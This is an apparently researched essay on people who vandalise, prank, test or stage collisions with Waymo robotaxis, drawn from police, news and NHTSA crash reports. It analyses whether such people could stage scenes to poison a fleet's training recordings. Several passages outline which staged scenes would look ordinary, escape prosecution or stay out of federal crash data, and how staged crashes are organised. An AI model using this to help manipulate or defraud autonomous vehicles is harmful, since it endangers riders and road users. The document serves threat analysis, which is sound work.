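People who repeatedly attack robotaxis tend to end up in police reports, and police can ask them why they did it. But prosecutors announce charges before any court has tested the evidence, and reporters often lose interest before a case ends. Of the people described below, only one is known to have been sentenced, a man in Arizona who pointed a gun at a Waymo driver.

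### A Jeep, some rocks and a gun

Waymo has tested self-driving vans around Phoenix, Arizona, since late 2016. It did most of the early testing in the suburb of Chandler, usually with a backup driver who could take over from the software. People who interfered with these vans were therefore usually confronting a backup driver too.

By December 2018 The Arizona Republic, a Phoenix newspaper, had counted 21 incidents involving Waymo vehicles in two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Some Arizona residents attacking Waymo self-driving vehicles* (2018). They ranged from shouting to slashed tyres, and in five cases people threw rocks. In KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019), a Chandler detective confirmed there had been at least that many. The true number is probably higher, because Waymo didn't report every incident and said only a handful had been serious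 enough to report.

Six of the 21 incidents involved the same Jeep. *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* (Stern, 2019) reports that police warned a Chandler man, presumably the Jeep's driver, for repeatedly trying to run Waymo vans off the road. He complained to The New York Times about the driverless programme, and his wife told the paper that he "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans. He seems to have both had a grievance and enjoyed himself. It isn't clear whether the warning stopped him.

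Another man, whom police described as elderly, threw rocks at Waymo vans on four occasions in September 2017. His motive and his reason for stopping are unknown.

It is also unclear whether the Republic's 21 incidents include all four of his attacks. Stern found that Chandler police had taken reports on three rock-throwers. If the Republic counted each of the elderly man's attacks separately, the three people would account for at least six rock cases, but the newspaper counted five. If it counted his attacks as one case, the three people would account for only three, unless one of the others also threw rocks more than once. Neither reading fits neatly, but the choice makes little difference to how much of the trouble came from two men:

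| How the 21 incidents treat the elderly man's four attacks | Known attacks in total | Attacks by him and the Jeep driver |
|---|---|---|
| As four incidents | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| As one incident | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Left out | 25 | 10 (40%) |

Other people in Chandler acted only once, as far as anyone knows, and openly told police why. In August 2018 a 69-year-old man aimed a handgun at a backup driver who was passing his driveway. He told police that he hated the cars and wanted to scare the driver. He also mentioned that an Uber self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian in neighbouring Tempe that March, so fear may have been part of his motive. In January 2019 a court sentenced him to a year of supervised probation. A drunk man who stood in front of a van told police that he was "sick and tired" of Waymos driving in his neighbourhood.

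In June 2018, a man in a battered white PT Cruiser followed a Waymo van through Tempe, brandished a metal pipe and made a gun shape with his hand. About a week later he harassed two more vans in Chandler, swerving near them and making faces. A Waymo representative told police that the company didn't want to prosecute but was worried because its backup drivers were switching to manual mode when they didn't know what he would do next. Police looked through photographs of the family of the car's registered owner but never identified the driver.

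His harassment therefore affected what the vans recorded. While a backup driver was steering, Waymo collected less evidence of how its software coped with an aggressive motorist. Nothing suggests that he wanted this, and he would have had trouble finding out that it had happened. People in Chandler said they bothered the cars because they disliked having them around or found it fun. None gave a motive related to recordings or training.

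### The former contract driver

The closest known case to an insider attack happened in Tempe on the night of January 30, 2020. A 31-year-old man in a Mazda swerved around a group of Waymo vans until one of them ran into the back of his car, according to 12News, a Phoenix television station. That van's driver went to the hospital with minor injuries. Another Waymo filmed the collision.

The man had driven Waymo's vans for a contractor, Genesis10, until his assignment ended nearly a year before the crash. He admitted to police that he had "brake-checked" the van, meaning he braked sharply to make the driver behind react. Police arrested him on felony charges of aggravated assault and criminal damage and misdemeanour charges of endangerment and reckless driving. He had no lawyer at his first, brief court appearance, according to KNAU's *Ex-Waymo Driver Accused Of Deliberately Causing Crash*.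 It is unclear how the case ended.

KNAU also reported that he was suspected of crashing his car into the van, but the account in which the van hit the Mazda fits his admission better. Which vehicle hit the other matters because, when a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the vehicle behind can seem at fault for following too closely. There is no sign that he arranged the crash for insurance money, though other people may do so.

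The former driver's most likely motive was a grudge. He had already faced misdemeanour charges over similar conduct towards Waymo vehicles in November 2019, and Chandler police were looking into other incidents. A driver who was simply bad-tempered probably wouldn't keep clashing with the vans he used to drive. Waymo called him "disgruntled" and said his assignment ended because he failed to meet its safety standards, but a company that has let someone go isn't a neutral judge of his motives, and the news reports don't give his own explanation.

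He had some of what a poisoner would need. As a contract driver of these vans, he probably had a good idea of where they went and how they behaved. He must have known that they carried cameras, though not necessarily how engineers chose recordings for training. The scene he arranged, a car braking suddenly, happens in normal traffic and is far more believable than a masked person with a cone. He apparently did this sort of thing more than once.

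But he made little effort to hide. He drove his own car within view of several Waymos after prosecutors had charged him over similar behaviour. Having worked inside the vans, he should have expected them to film him. That suggests he wanted to hurt or frighten the company's drivers more than to deceive its engineers. Nothing in the reports indicates that he cared what later vans would do.

The van was also in manual mode, according to Waymo, so a human was driving when it hit the Mazda and the recording did not show a mistake by the software. The man may not have known this, because a van with someone in the driver's seat looks much the same from outside in either mode. Even if the software had been driving, the obvious correction would have been to leave more room behind an erratic car, which is a reasonable lesson. A single crash would be a poor way to teach the software a harmful one.

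### Tyres, windscreens and another cone

Two later prosecutions in San Francisco involve driverless cars. In July 2024 the San Francisco District Attorney (2024) announced 17 vandalism charges against a 36-year-old defendant. Cameras on the Waymo cars recorded all of the alleged attacks, which took place between June 24 and June 26 in the Tenderloin, a neighbourhood in the city centre.

News reports describe all 17 charges as tyre slashings. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't specify how the damage was done, but it links the charges to another case in which the same defendant allegedly stabbed tyres in a convoy of three Waymos. Each of the 17 charges alleges more than $400 of damage, so the total would be more than $6,800. The defendant pleaded not guilty, and the court ordered detention without bail.

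The prosecutors gave no motive. Seventeen attacks in three days look more like a fixation than a passing impulse, but the cause could have been a grudge against Waymo, distress or something else. It is also unclear how the case ended.

The following year, prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over four attacks in the nearby South of Market district. The San Francisco District Attorney's *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (2025) lists what he allegedly did:

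- On the morning of July 4, 2025, he dived onto a Waymo's hood and put a traffic cone on its sensors.
- At 9:09am on July 29, he damaged another car's tyres and wing mirror.
- Less than half an hour later, near the same corner, he damaged the roof sensor and a windscreen wiper on a third car.
- On the afternoon of August 11, he yelled incoherently and stamped on the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside until it caved in.

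The yelling suggests distress, but the description comes from a prosecutor and covers only one of the four attacks. Someone angry at Waymo and calm enough to walk from one car to the next could just as well have carried out the morning attacks on July 29. The defendant was in custody when prosecutors announced the charges, and they planned to ask the court to keep him there. The outcome of this case is unclear too.

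The first of these attacks resembles Safe Street Rebel's conings, but this man allegedly threw himself onto the car, and there is no sign that he was making a political point.

### Thirty eggings and no charge

The Denver egg-thrower is a bearded man with a ponytail, apparently in his forties. He started in September 2026, the month Waymo began offering rides in the city. He stops his silver Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, blocks it in with cones from the boot and throws eggs at it, sometimes without getting out, then drives off.

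The total of 30 eggings comes from Waymo, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), although some coverage attributes the figure to the police. A company investigator reported seven of the eggings to the police, who believe that one man was responsible. Tangermann dates seven eggings to October alone, and these are probably the same seven. The link between this man and the other 23 or so therefore depends more on Waymo's investigation.

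His motive is unknown. Tangermann suggested that he might resent driverless taxis, because the Toyota belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service that competes with Waymo. The timing fits, since he started as soon as Waymo arrived. But it isn't certain that he drives for Lyft. If he does, the job may explain only how he keeps finding Waymos, because he would spend the day on the same streets.

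Denver's prosecutors have declined to charge him. "Because there was no damage, we don’t believe that a crime was committed," their spokesman told The Denver Post. On this view, egging a car dirties it but doesn't damage it, and Waymo would have to seek the cleaning cost in a civil claim. The spokesman's explanation doesn't cover whether trapping a car with cones could itself be an offence.

The prosecutors are gathering evidence of possible damage and then plan to work with the city attorney on "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop", according to *Why is a man egging Waymo taxis?* (Sarnowski, 2026). So the spokesman's remark seems to describe the evidence they had at the time, and proof of harm to the paint or sensors could change their minds. On December 3, Stumpf reported that officials were still considering whether the man had committed a crime.

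Waymo argues that it has suffered a loss, but reports differ on what the $2,000 figure covers. Tangermann reports it as the total cost of the incidents, Slashdot as the amount Waymo spent on cleaning, and Stumpf as the most Waymo had to pay to clean the egged cars. These accounts are consistent if $2,000 was the cleaning bill for all 30 cars, or about $67 each, which is a believable price for a thorough wash. At $2,000 per car, the bill would have been $60,000, which contradicts Tangermann's total. Waymo also took the cars out of service for a time, and the $2,000 doesn't seem to include lost fares.

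Of all the repeat offenders, the Denver man has come closest to producing a pattern in a fleet's recordings. He has apparently created much the same scene about 30 times in one city within three months. Part of it would look normal, because cars do stop in front of other cars and cones do appear on roads. But the eggs let Waymo's staff recognise each scene as his, and they are presumably why he does it.

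### How a few people make many incidents

Chandler is the only one of these places with a published count of all incidents known to police, and two men were responsible for 40 to 48 per cent of them. The totals elsewhere are unknown, but single offenders still account for large numbers. The defendant in the 2024 San Francisco case allegedly damaged more Waymos in three days than Safe Street Rebel stopped on its busiest night, and roughly three times as many as crowds are known to have burned since the start of that year.

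Some of this concentration comes from how offenders get caught. If each attack has a 10 per cent chance of becoming known, someone who attacks once has only that chance of appearing in the records, while someone who attacks 30 times has a chance of about 96 per cent (1 − 0.9³⁰). Known offenders will therefore be more persistent, on average, than offenders in general.

That doesn't by itself exaggerate the share of *incidents* that repeat offenders cause, since every attack in the example is equally likely to come to light. But once Waymo's investigator knew about the Corolla, the company could search its recordings for the same car and find eggings that nobody would otherwise have connected, while attacks by people who acted once would get no such search.

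The files can also undercount repeat offenders, because incidents involving the same person may not be connected. In March 2018, two days after the fatal Uber crash, someone in a dark grey Camry tried to force a Waymo van off the road in Tempe. Police never found the car, so no one can tell whether the driver did this only once or was responsible for several of the other reports. Backup drivers could remember a Jeep that kept coming back, but with nobody in the driver's seat, someone at the company has to notice the resemblance between recordings.

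The concentration seems too strong for these effects to fully explain. In Chandler, the Jeep alone accounts for more than a quarter of the 21 incidents, and its driver was conspicuous enough to be noticed without a special search. Because one person can cause many incidents, the number of incidents is a bad measure of how many people are hostile to robotaxis. An estimate of the number of motivated manipulators should start by counting people, then consider how much each would do.

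Staging enough scenes to mislead a fleet would take repetition, and these cases also show that some people will keep going for months without an organisation behind them or any obvious reward beyond the act. But they have done so only when they could see a result, as the Jeep driver could when a van braked and the Denver man can when the egg lands.

### Arrests, charges and Waymo's choices

Detention is the only measure that clearly interrupted any of these campaigns. Charges alone failed to stop the offender at least once and perhaps twice. The former contract driver had faced charges for about two months when he braked in front of the van in Tempe. If the 2025 allegations in San Francisco are true, that defendant attacked four Waymos while on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. People who act out of anger or distress may not think much about a court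 date, but a patient manipulator probably would, so these cases don't show that the law would be equally ineffective against one.

Waymo has a large say in whether a case is brought. By the end of 2018 it had not pressed charges in any of the Arizona incidents, according to KTAR News, although prosecutors could still pursue the gunman. The company said it gave police photographs and videos when it thought an incident was dangerous, but in the PT Cruiser case it showed officers the footage and wouldn't let them keep it. In July 2018, a man in Tempe stopped the van by pretending to throw a large rock. The backup driver declined to help prosecute him and only wanted the incident on record in case it happened again.

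By 2024 Waymo's cameras were central to the prosecution in the Tenderloin, and in Denver a Waymo investigator went to the police. Yet after the attack on Sherman Watson's car in May 2026, police reportedly couldn't seek a warrant for the footage without the company's backing. Waymo seems to decide case by case whether to support a prosecution. A would-be offender therefore can't count on Waymo staying silent, but Waymo may still have noticed an incident that was never prosecuted.

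Damage to the car also affects whether someone faces charges. The man Los Angeles police arrested in July 2026 faced possible vandalism charges over a single attack, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*. The Denver man has apparently trapped about 30 cars and faces no charges. The comparison is rough because the two cities have different laws and prosecutors. Still, under the Denver prosecutors' reasoning, someone can interfere with a robotaxi many times without committing a crime if the car isn't damaged.

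Someone could also stage a scene for the cameras without damaging the car or anything else, for example by parking oddly, standing at a kerb or putting a cone where it doesn't belong. Unless the scene caused a crash or broke a traffic rule, prosecutors who thought like Denver's would have nothing to charge, and police would probably have no reason to open a file.

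## Pranks, tests and boxing in

People who play tricks on robotaxis often break nothing, so they seldom appear in police files. Most of what is known about them comes from videos they or bystanders posted. Their motives overlap, but asking what would have disappointed them helps tell those motives apart. A curious person learns something even if the car drives on. Someone who wants entertainment needs the car to do something funny, and a harasser needs it to stay stopped. A researcher has to record the failures too, and rule out other explanations.

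### Fifty orders for one dead end

At dusk one day in July 2025, about 50 people went to a dead-end street in San Francisco and all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, organised the prank and announced it on X in October. He called it the first "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a server with requests. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes his account of what followed. Nobody got into the cars, which left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee for each. The company eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning.

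The exact location and the number of cars are uncertain. Walz called the place the city's longest dead-end street. Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster* (2025) puts it on Telegraph Hill, near Coit Tower, while SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street in Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025) guessed it was near the Presidio. Headlines said that 50 cars came, but 50 is the number of people who ordered one. Fewer may have arrived, because Waymo said, according to Carscoops, that its system automatically limits rides to one area and had kept more cars from coming.

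Walz described his plan in his posts but gave no purpose beyond it. He wrote that he felt "back in middle school" and that people cheered whenever another car showed up. The Star's *The tech jester who pranks San Francisco* (2025), a New York Times profile published a few days before he revealed the prank, describes his projects as a way to amuse himself and keep his skills sharp. "You have to follow through on your ideas", he told the paper, or you might stop having them. He seems to have done it mainly for entertainment, and partly out of curiosity. He also praised Waymo's response and compared the evening to the end of a big concert, which people with a grudge don't usually do. Wilkins, in *Man Launches “World’s First Waymo DDoS”*, drew the same contrast between Walz and the activists who put cones on cars in protest.

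Others saw a weakness that a hostile person could use. Hoodline quotes an X user who imagined people jamming city traffic this way on election day. A year later, Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, used the prank to illustrate how attackers could disrupt the systems around a robotaxi without steering it. But the prank exploited dispatch, the system that sends cars to riders. The cars drove normally, and their recordings would have shown a real queue on a real street, so a fleet trained on them would have learned nothing false.

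The prank is more informative about organisation. For about $250 in fees, Walz got some 50 people to stage a scene together, and the prank apparently stayed out of the news for three months. A manipulator with that many helpers could spread staged scenes across 50 accounts, so that no single customer looked suspicious. But keeping the helpers interested would be much harder. Walz's group had its fun that same evening and only had to wait for the credit, while the manipulator's helpers would have to do something dull every week, with no cheering and no result.

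The publicity doesn't seem to have hurt Walz. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hires ‘Jester’ Who Hacked Silicon Valley for Fun* that OpenAI hired him the following March.

### A stop sign on a T-shirt

Jason Carr, an Arizona e-bike enthusiast who makes online videos, ran the best-documented public test of how a robotaxi reacts. He wore a T-shirt printed with a stop sign and showed it to passing Waymos. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the test to about May 2024.

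In his first video, Carr came out from behind parked cars and a Waymo stopped. Commenters objected that the car might have braked for a person about to step into the road, regardless of his shirt. So he tried again from the pavement, and Mulach reports in *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* that cars stopped in three of four further tests. They drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Carscoops reports mixed results at night, perhaps because cloth reflects less light than a real sign.

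Carr's stunt became something close to an experiment. He took an objection seriously, changed one condition and published the misses. Hiding the shirt served as a rough control, since the same man was still standing there. But with only four tests, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 per cent, assuming each test had the same chance of success.

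He suspected that the cars took him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. Waymo didn't immediately respond to Carscoops, but FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix* quotes a statement about another incident, in which the company said it prepares its cars for that situation. His explanation is therefore plausible, and if he is right, stopping was a fairly sensible mistake.

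This matters for training because the right correction isn't obvious. If the Critic, Waymo's program for finding bad driving, flags the stop as unnecessary, the fleet should learn to ignore stop signs on clothing, but it would be dangerous if it also became less willing to stop for a worker holding a sign. A burning car doesn't create that ambiguity. There is no evidence that Carr wanted to create it, and since he published the videos, Waymo's staff could easily have worked out what was on his chest.

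Carr's first video was in effect also a step-out test, in which someone moves into a car's path to see whether it brakes. This probably happens often but goes unreported, because a car that brakes and drives on isn't news. In late 2024, a few laughing cyclists held up a Waymo in San Francisco's Golden Gate Park by weaving in and out of the lane ahead. The incident is known because a Washington Post reporter was in the car, and the Anchorage Daily News reprinted the story as *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024). Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the reporter, "We see a lot of prank-type behavior", but the article gives no count.

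A person who runs in front of a car isn't always testing it. In July 2022, someone ran in front of a self-driving Waymo in Tempe at 3am. The backup driver braked in time, but the person then jumped on the hood and punctured the windscreen, injuring the driver. Waymo called the person "erratic", according to InsideEVs' *Pedestrians Attack Waymo Self-Driving Cars In Arizona, California*.

Old tests may also be a poor guide to how the cars behave now. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes two police officers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, who were discussing how Waymos had started to drive more like humans when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Anyone relying on a trick from 2024 would have to keep testing it.

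### Backflips at two in the morning

Around 2am on August 31, 2025, a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District surrounded some Waymos, and a man in a football jersey did backflips off the hood of one while people cheered. At one point, three cars were stuck. Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, reports that the car the crowd blocked was empty and had no visible damage, and that police cleared a path for it but didn't confirm any arrests.

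Wang also interviewed Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser on self-driving cars, who warned that "we're teaching artificial intelligence that people are dangerous". Hers is one of the few public remarks about street interference that mention what the cars might learn. The risk seems small in this case, because staying put was the right response, as it was in the crowd attacks. It would be harmful if cars became hesitant around ordinary pedestrians, but one rowdy night is unlikely to cause that.

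Some people perform stunts from inside the car. *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl, 2026) describes young people in Santa Monica who leaned out of the windows of a moving Waymo to take selfies in June 2026. A witness thought one of the boys was eight or nine. They took advantage of having no driver to tell them to sit down. Waymo suspended the account, which shows that it can act against the account behind a ride when it finds out what happened.

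### Blocking the rider

In September 2024, two men stopped a Waymo on Mission Street to reach its passenger and get her phone number. According to KQED, one man stood in front of the car at a red light, left, and came back with a second man. He may have realised the first time that the car would not push past him. The car remained stuck after the men had gone, until the passenger pressed a support button.

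The Washington Post interviewed her and three other riders who said they had been harassed or had felt threatened, but the other three cases differed from hers. A car full of young men followed two sisters home, honking and shouting at them. The Waymo kept driving, which was a problem because one sister was afraid of leading the men to her house and didn't know how to change the route. In another case, a man tried to get into a Waymo at a red light and briefly showed what looked like a knife. The fourth rider was caught behind two drivers who were fighting with each other, so nobody was interfering with her car.

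Waymo called such incidents "extremely rare" but gave no number. It told KQED that it was providing about 100,000 rides a week at the time. Even a rate of one incident per 100,000 rides would mean about one a week.

Harassers know how to exploit a cautious car, but they have no interest in what it learns.

### Caught in a street party

In a street takeover, a crowd closes a road without permission, usually to perform stunts. The closest well-documented case involving Waymo followed the Dolores Hill Bomb, an unofficial event each July in which hundreds of skateboarders race down a steep San Francisco street. On July 9, 2022, soon after the event, people surrounded a Waymo, jumped on its hood and roof, and sprayed it with paint. InsideEVs thought the car was just in the wrong place, since skateboarders at the 2020 event had attacked an ordinary SUV.

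A Waymo employee was driving at the time and eventually steered the car out of the crowd. A driverless car would probably have waited for the crowd to disperse or for police to arrive, as the cars in the Marina did. But the difficulty of freeing a driverless car doesn't mean the crowd gathered because of it, and these crowds are little evidence of who would test one deliberately.

### A neighbour with cones

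One San Francisco resident did want a lasting change. Waymos kept driving into a dead-end street, and complaints to the city had apparently gone unanswered, so the resident blocked the entrance with cones. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* quotes the resident's sign, which asked human drivers to put the cones back after entering "so we can continue to try to block the Waymo cars". Other people on Reddit reported the same problem.

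This resident comes closer to a motivated manipulator than Walz or Carr. The resident used cones night after night to make an open street look closed and change where a fleet drove. If Waymo had wrongly concluded from its recordings that the street was closed, its cars might have stayed away even without the cones, which the resident would have welcomed.

But the cones only had to block the cars, and there is no evidence that the resident was thinking about training. Anyone who could read the sign, including Waymo's staff, could also learn the trick from it. The resident would presumably have been just as happy if Waymo had changed its map on request. Still, an annoyed neighbour can see whether fewer cars come and, unlike a prankster, has a reason to keep going for months.

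### Why testers matter more than arsonists

Testers have skills that a manipulator would need and an arsonist wouldn't. Carr learned which version of his trick worked in which conditions, and he could repeat it whenever a Waymo passed. A man on the pavement in a printed T-shirt also looks much more like ordinary traffic than a burning car does. Waymo may therefore never notice that somebody stepped off a kerb on purpose, though it knows which of its cars burned.

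Carr could see within seconds whether a car stopped, but not whether Waymo selected the recording, how it labelled him or what it decided the car should have done. Without that information, even testers who can reliably fool the current software learn little about how to mislead the next version.

The known testers also wanted a reaction they could see, and usually an audience. Carr posted his results, the man in the Marina had a cheering crowd, and even Walz posted about his prank after waiting three months. Such habits would hinder someone staging scenes to mislead a fleet. But if Walz had never posted, his prank might still be unknown outside Waymo and his friends. The public cases are therefore good evidence that many testers want attention, but only weak evidence that nearly all do.

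### What gets filmed

Video also makes tricks look more successful than they are. Suppose 100 people try to fool a robotaxi and ten succeed. If half of the successes but only 2 per cent of the failures end up online, viewers will see about five successes and two failures, so a trick that works 10 per cent of the time will seem to work about 70 per cent of the time. Carr's misses at night are useful because few people post videos in which nothing happens. A quiet, believable scene would make an even duller video, so the tests that matter most for training are the least likely to be seen.

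A video also doesn't establish why people did something. SFist's *Some Joker Does Flips Off a Waymo* (2025) attributed the Marina backflips to hooliganism. Government Technology's *Why are people doing backflips off of Waymo robotaxis?* gave the reason as "Because they don't like them." The available accounts of these articles don't quote the man who did the flips.

In Austin in 2025, a group held up a Waymo for nearly 20 minutes, and somebody put a cone in front of it. *Smart Cars for Not So Smart People* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the people were apparently trying to get the car to accept them as passengers and said they were on the phone to customer support. They may just have been confused customers, though a short clip of the scene could pass for a protest or a prank. When a viewer asked whether they had been trying to make a TikTok, the woman who filmed them replied that they had never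 explained.

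## Crash reports of apparently staged collisions

Someone who wants money from a robotaxi company could pretend that one of its cars hit them. The pretence only works if it looks like an ordinary accident, so it resembles a scene staged to mislead a fleet's training more closely than egging or coning a car does. In two crash reports from 2024, one about a cyclist in San Francisco and the other about a pedestrian in Los Angeles, Waymo said the person might have touched its car on purpose.

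### What companies have to report

Both reports date from when NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was in force. The order defined a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi company had to report any crash if the automated system had been on in the 30 seconds before it.

The company had only one day to report a crash that sent someone to hospital or involved a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and it had to file an update on the tenth day. A pedestrian could count as involved without being hit, if they had allegedly helped cause the crash by influencing how a vehicle drove.

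The companies write the narratives themselves. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must file a report even if it hasn't verified the allegation or disagrees with it. It must pass on new information it receives later, but it doesn't have to look for any. NHTSA publishes the text as the company submitted it, apart from redactions.

When NHTSA issued the order in April 2023, a company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $26,315 a day for each violation, so Waymo had good reason to report doubtful cases. Filing a report is therefore not an admission that the car hit anyone. But the narrative isn't neutral, because the company may later have to defend itself against the person described in it.

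California has had a separate, narrower rule. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, reported in early 2026 that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report crashes within ten days, but only for cars being tested. Most of Waymo's driving in the state is commercial service, which the rule didn't cover. Waymo filed no state report, for example, on a six-car pileup in January 2025 that involved one of its cars and killed a man in another vehicle. The DMV was planning new rules that would also cover commercial service and require companies to report injuries within 24 hours.

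### A cyclist outside a garage

Just before 1pm on July 6, 2024, a Waymo was leaving a parking garage on Mission Street in San Francisco when it stopped for a cyclist coming from the left. Waymo (2024) told the DMV that the cyclist passed in front of the stationary car, slowed and appeared to start getting off. The cyclist then put a hand on the front passenger side, moved the bicycle back slightly, dropped it and fell to the ground. Emergency services reportedly took the cyclist to hospital. Waymo found no damage to the car.

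Waymo wrote that the event "may involve intentional contact" and that it wasn't clear whether the car and the bicycle had touched. Waymo also wrote that the cyclist's hand touched the car, so the doubt seems to be about the bicycle.

The order of events looks suspicious because a cyclist who lost their balance might grab a car and then fall, but probably wouldn't back the bicycle up in between. Still, someone who felt faint or confused might do something similar. Neither the state nor the federal report includes the cyclist's account or mentions a demand for money.

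The federal version, NHTSA's *Report 30270-8039* (2024), lists the San Francisco police as the investigating agency, but it is unclear what they concluded. A test driver was in the car and could have told the police what happened.

The test driver's presence may also explain why the DMV has a report. The Frisc was puzzled that Waymo had reported this incident and not some more serious ones. If the car was being tested, the state rule would have applied to it.

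Waymo first reported the incident to NHTSA on July 7 and listed a media report of a crash as one of its reasons for filing, so some outlet must have covered it within a day. The San Francisco Chronicle's article, which The Frisc mentions, came two months later. The public allegation therefore came early, but that doesn't show who made it or whether the cyclist wanted compensation.

### A pedestrian at four in the morning

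The Los Angeles incident happened at 4:04am one day in November 2024, with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Waymo's narrative in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9234* (2024), the car slowed for a pedestrian crossing from right to left. It began to speed up once the pedestrian had passed, then slowed again because the pedestrian had turned round and was coming towards it.

The pedestrian, who later claimed a minor injury, may have touched the driver's side of the car. The car's reported speed was 4 miles per hour, about a brisk walking pace. Waymo again found no damage and wrote that any contact might have been intentional.

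Waymo says it received notice of an alleged collision, which suggests that it hadn't already identified the event as a crash. If the pedestrian had said nothing, there might have been no report. The public version omits the exact dates, so it is unclear how long the pedestrian waited to complain.

Turning back towards a moving car is odd. The later injury claim gives this case a stronger link to money than the San Francisco one, though claiming an injury isn't the same as asking to be paid for it. A person in the road at that hour might also have turned back because they were drunk, angry at the car or hoping for a ride, and could still have been hurt.

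In NHTSA's *Report 30270-10346* (2025), on a collision in Austin, Waymo first listed the severity of any injury as unknown, then updated its account after learning that a pedestrian had allegedly been hurt. The delay isn't suspicious in itself, because people often don't notice an injury until later.

Neither the San Francisco nor the Los Angeles report establishes fraud. Each gives only Waymo's account of a few seconds, and Waymo used no stronger word than "may". The ten-day updates repeat the original text unchanged, so Waymo apparently learned nothing in that time that settled either case.

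### Looking for more cases

At least two narratives in the federal data use the phrase "intentional contact" about someone who may have faked a collision. This count can't be turned into a rate.

Waymo may describe other suspicious cases in different words. A search for one phrase can easily miss staged collisions and return ones that were not staged. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-3324* (2022), Waymo's account of the July 2022 windscreen attack in Tempe simply describes what the pedestrian did. The attack was plainly deliberate, but nobody would mistake it for an accident.

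A more serious problem is that a convincingly staged collision would look like any other crash in the data. If Waymo believed that its car had knocked someone over, it would have no reason to mention intentional contact. So if the people in these two reports were pretending, they failed to convince the company.

The public data also can't show whether the same person keeps having accidents with robotaxis. NHTSA gives each car an identifier, so outsiders can find several reports about one car, but it removes personal information about the people involved. Waymo, an insurer or the police would have to link the accidents to one person.

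Both federal copies also have a gap in the narrative marked as possible confidential business information, although Waymo says it doesn't redact its narratives. It is unclear what was removed or who removed it. The state's copy of the San Francisco report is more useful in one respect, because it gives the date and the street.

### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, now gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. A pedestrian's or cyclist's involvement puts a crash in that category only if a vehicle strikes them or someone goes to hospital, and no longer if they merely influenced how a car drove.

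For other crashes, a company has to report property damage only if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000, if its own car was the only vehicle involved, or if its car struck another vehicle or object. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example that companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi and causes minor damage.

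The effect on staged collisions depends on how somebody stages them:

| What happens | Rule from May 2023 | Rule since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian alleges that a robotaxi struck them and caused a minor injury | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| A pedestrian walks into a stopped robotaxi and alleges a minor injury, with no hospital visit or damage | Report within one day | Possibly no report, depending on what counts as a strike |
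| A driver brakes sharply and a robotaxi hits the car from behind, causing $500 of damage | Monthly report | Monthly report |
| A driver reverses into a robotaxi, causing $500 of damage, and later alleges a sore neck without going to hospital | Monthly report | No report |

Waymo would still have to report the San Francisco incident today because of the alleged hospital visit. It would have to report the Los Angeles incident only if the pedestrian alleged that the car had struck them. A person who wanted money would probably allege this, and Waymo would have to report the allegation even if it didn't believe it. Most false claims by pedestrians should therefore still reach NHTSA, but a driver who stages a gentle bump could now stay out of the federal data.

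In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that it wanted to concentrate on the reports that had been most useful in its safety reviews. It did not intend to make fraud harder to find. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. The agency is looking for defects in cars, so it has little reason to investigate whether a pedestrian was acting.

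### How people stage crashes with human drivers

People staged crashes for insurance money long before there were robotaxis. In a common version, a driver pulls in front of the victim and brakes hard to get hit from behind. A second car sometimes boxes the victim in or gives the first driver an excuse to brake. In another version, a driver waves the victim out of a side street, hits them and then denies having waved. A pedestrian can also step into the path of a slow car and fall.

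The more profitable schemes need several people. Some sit in the car as passengers so each can claim an injury, others recruit them, and a dishonest doctor or lawyer may inflate the claims. In New Orleans, federal prosecutors charged dozens of people, including lawyers, over a scheme involving deliberate collisions with large lorries. The organisers presumably chose lorries because commercial insurance can pay much more than an ordinary driver's policy. A robotaxi could appeal to such organisers for the same reason.

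Staged crashes are hard to count even when both drivers are human, because a successful one goes into the records as an accident. Estimates of insurance fraud also tend to combine staged crashes with exaggerated injuries and other false claims. These estimates would be a poor guide to how many people might stage a crash with a robotaxi.

The two Waymo incidents look much simpler than an organised scheme. Each involved one person at walking pace or slower, and neither narrative mentions an accomplice. If these people were pretending, they may have acted on impulse.

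### A rich company with cameras

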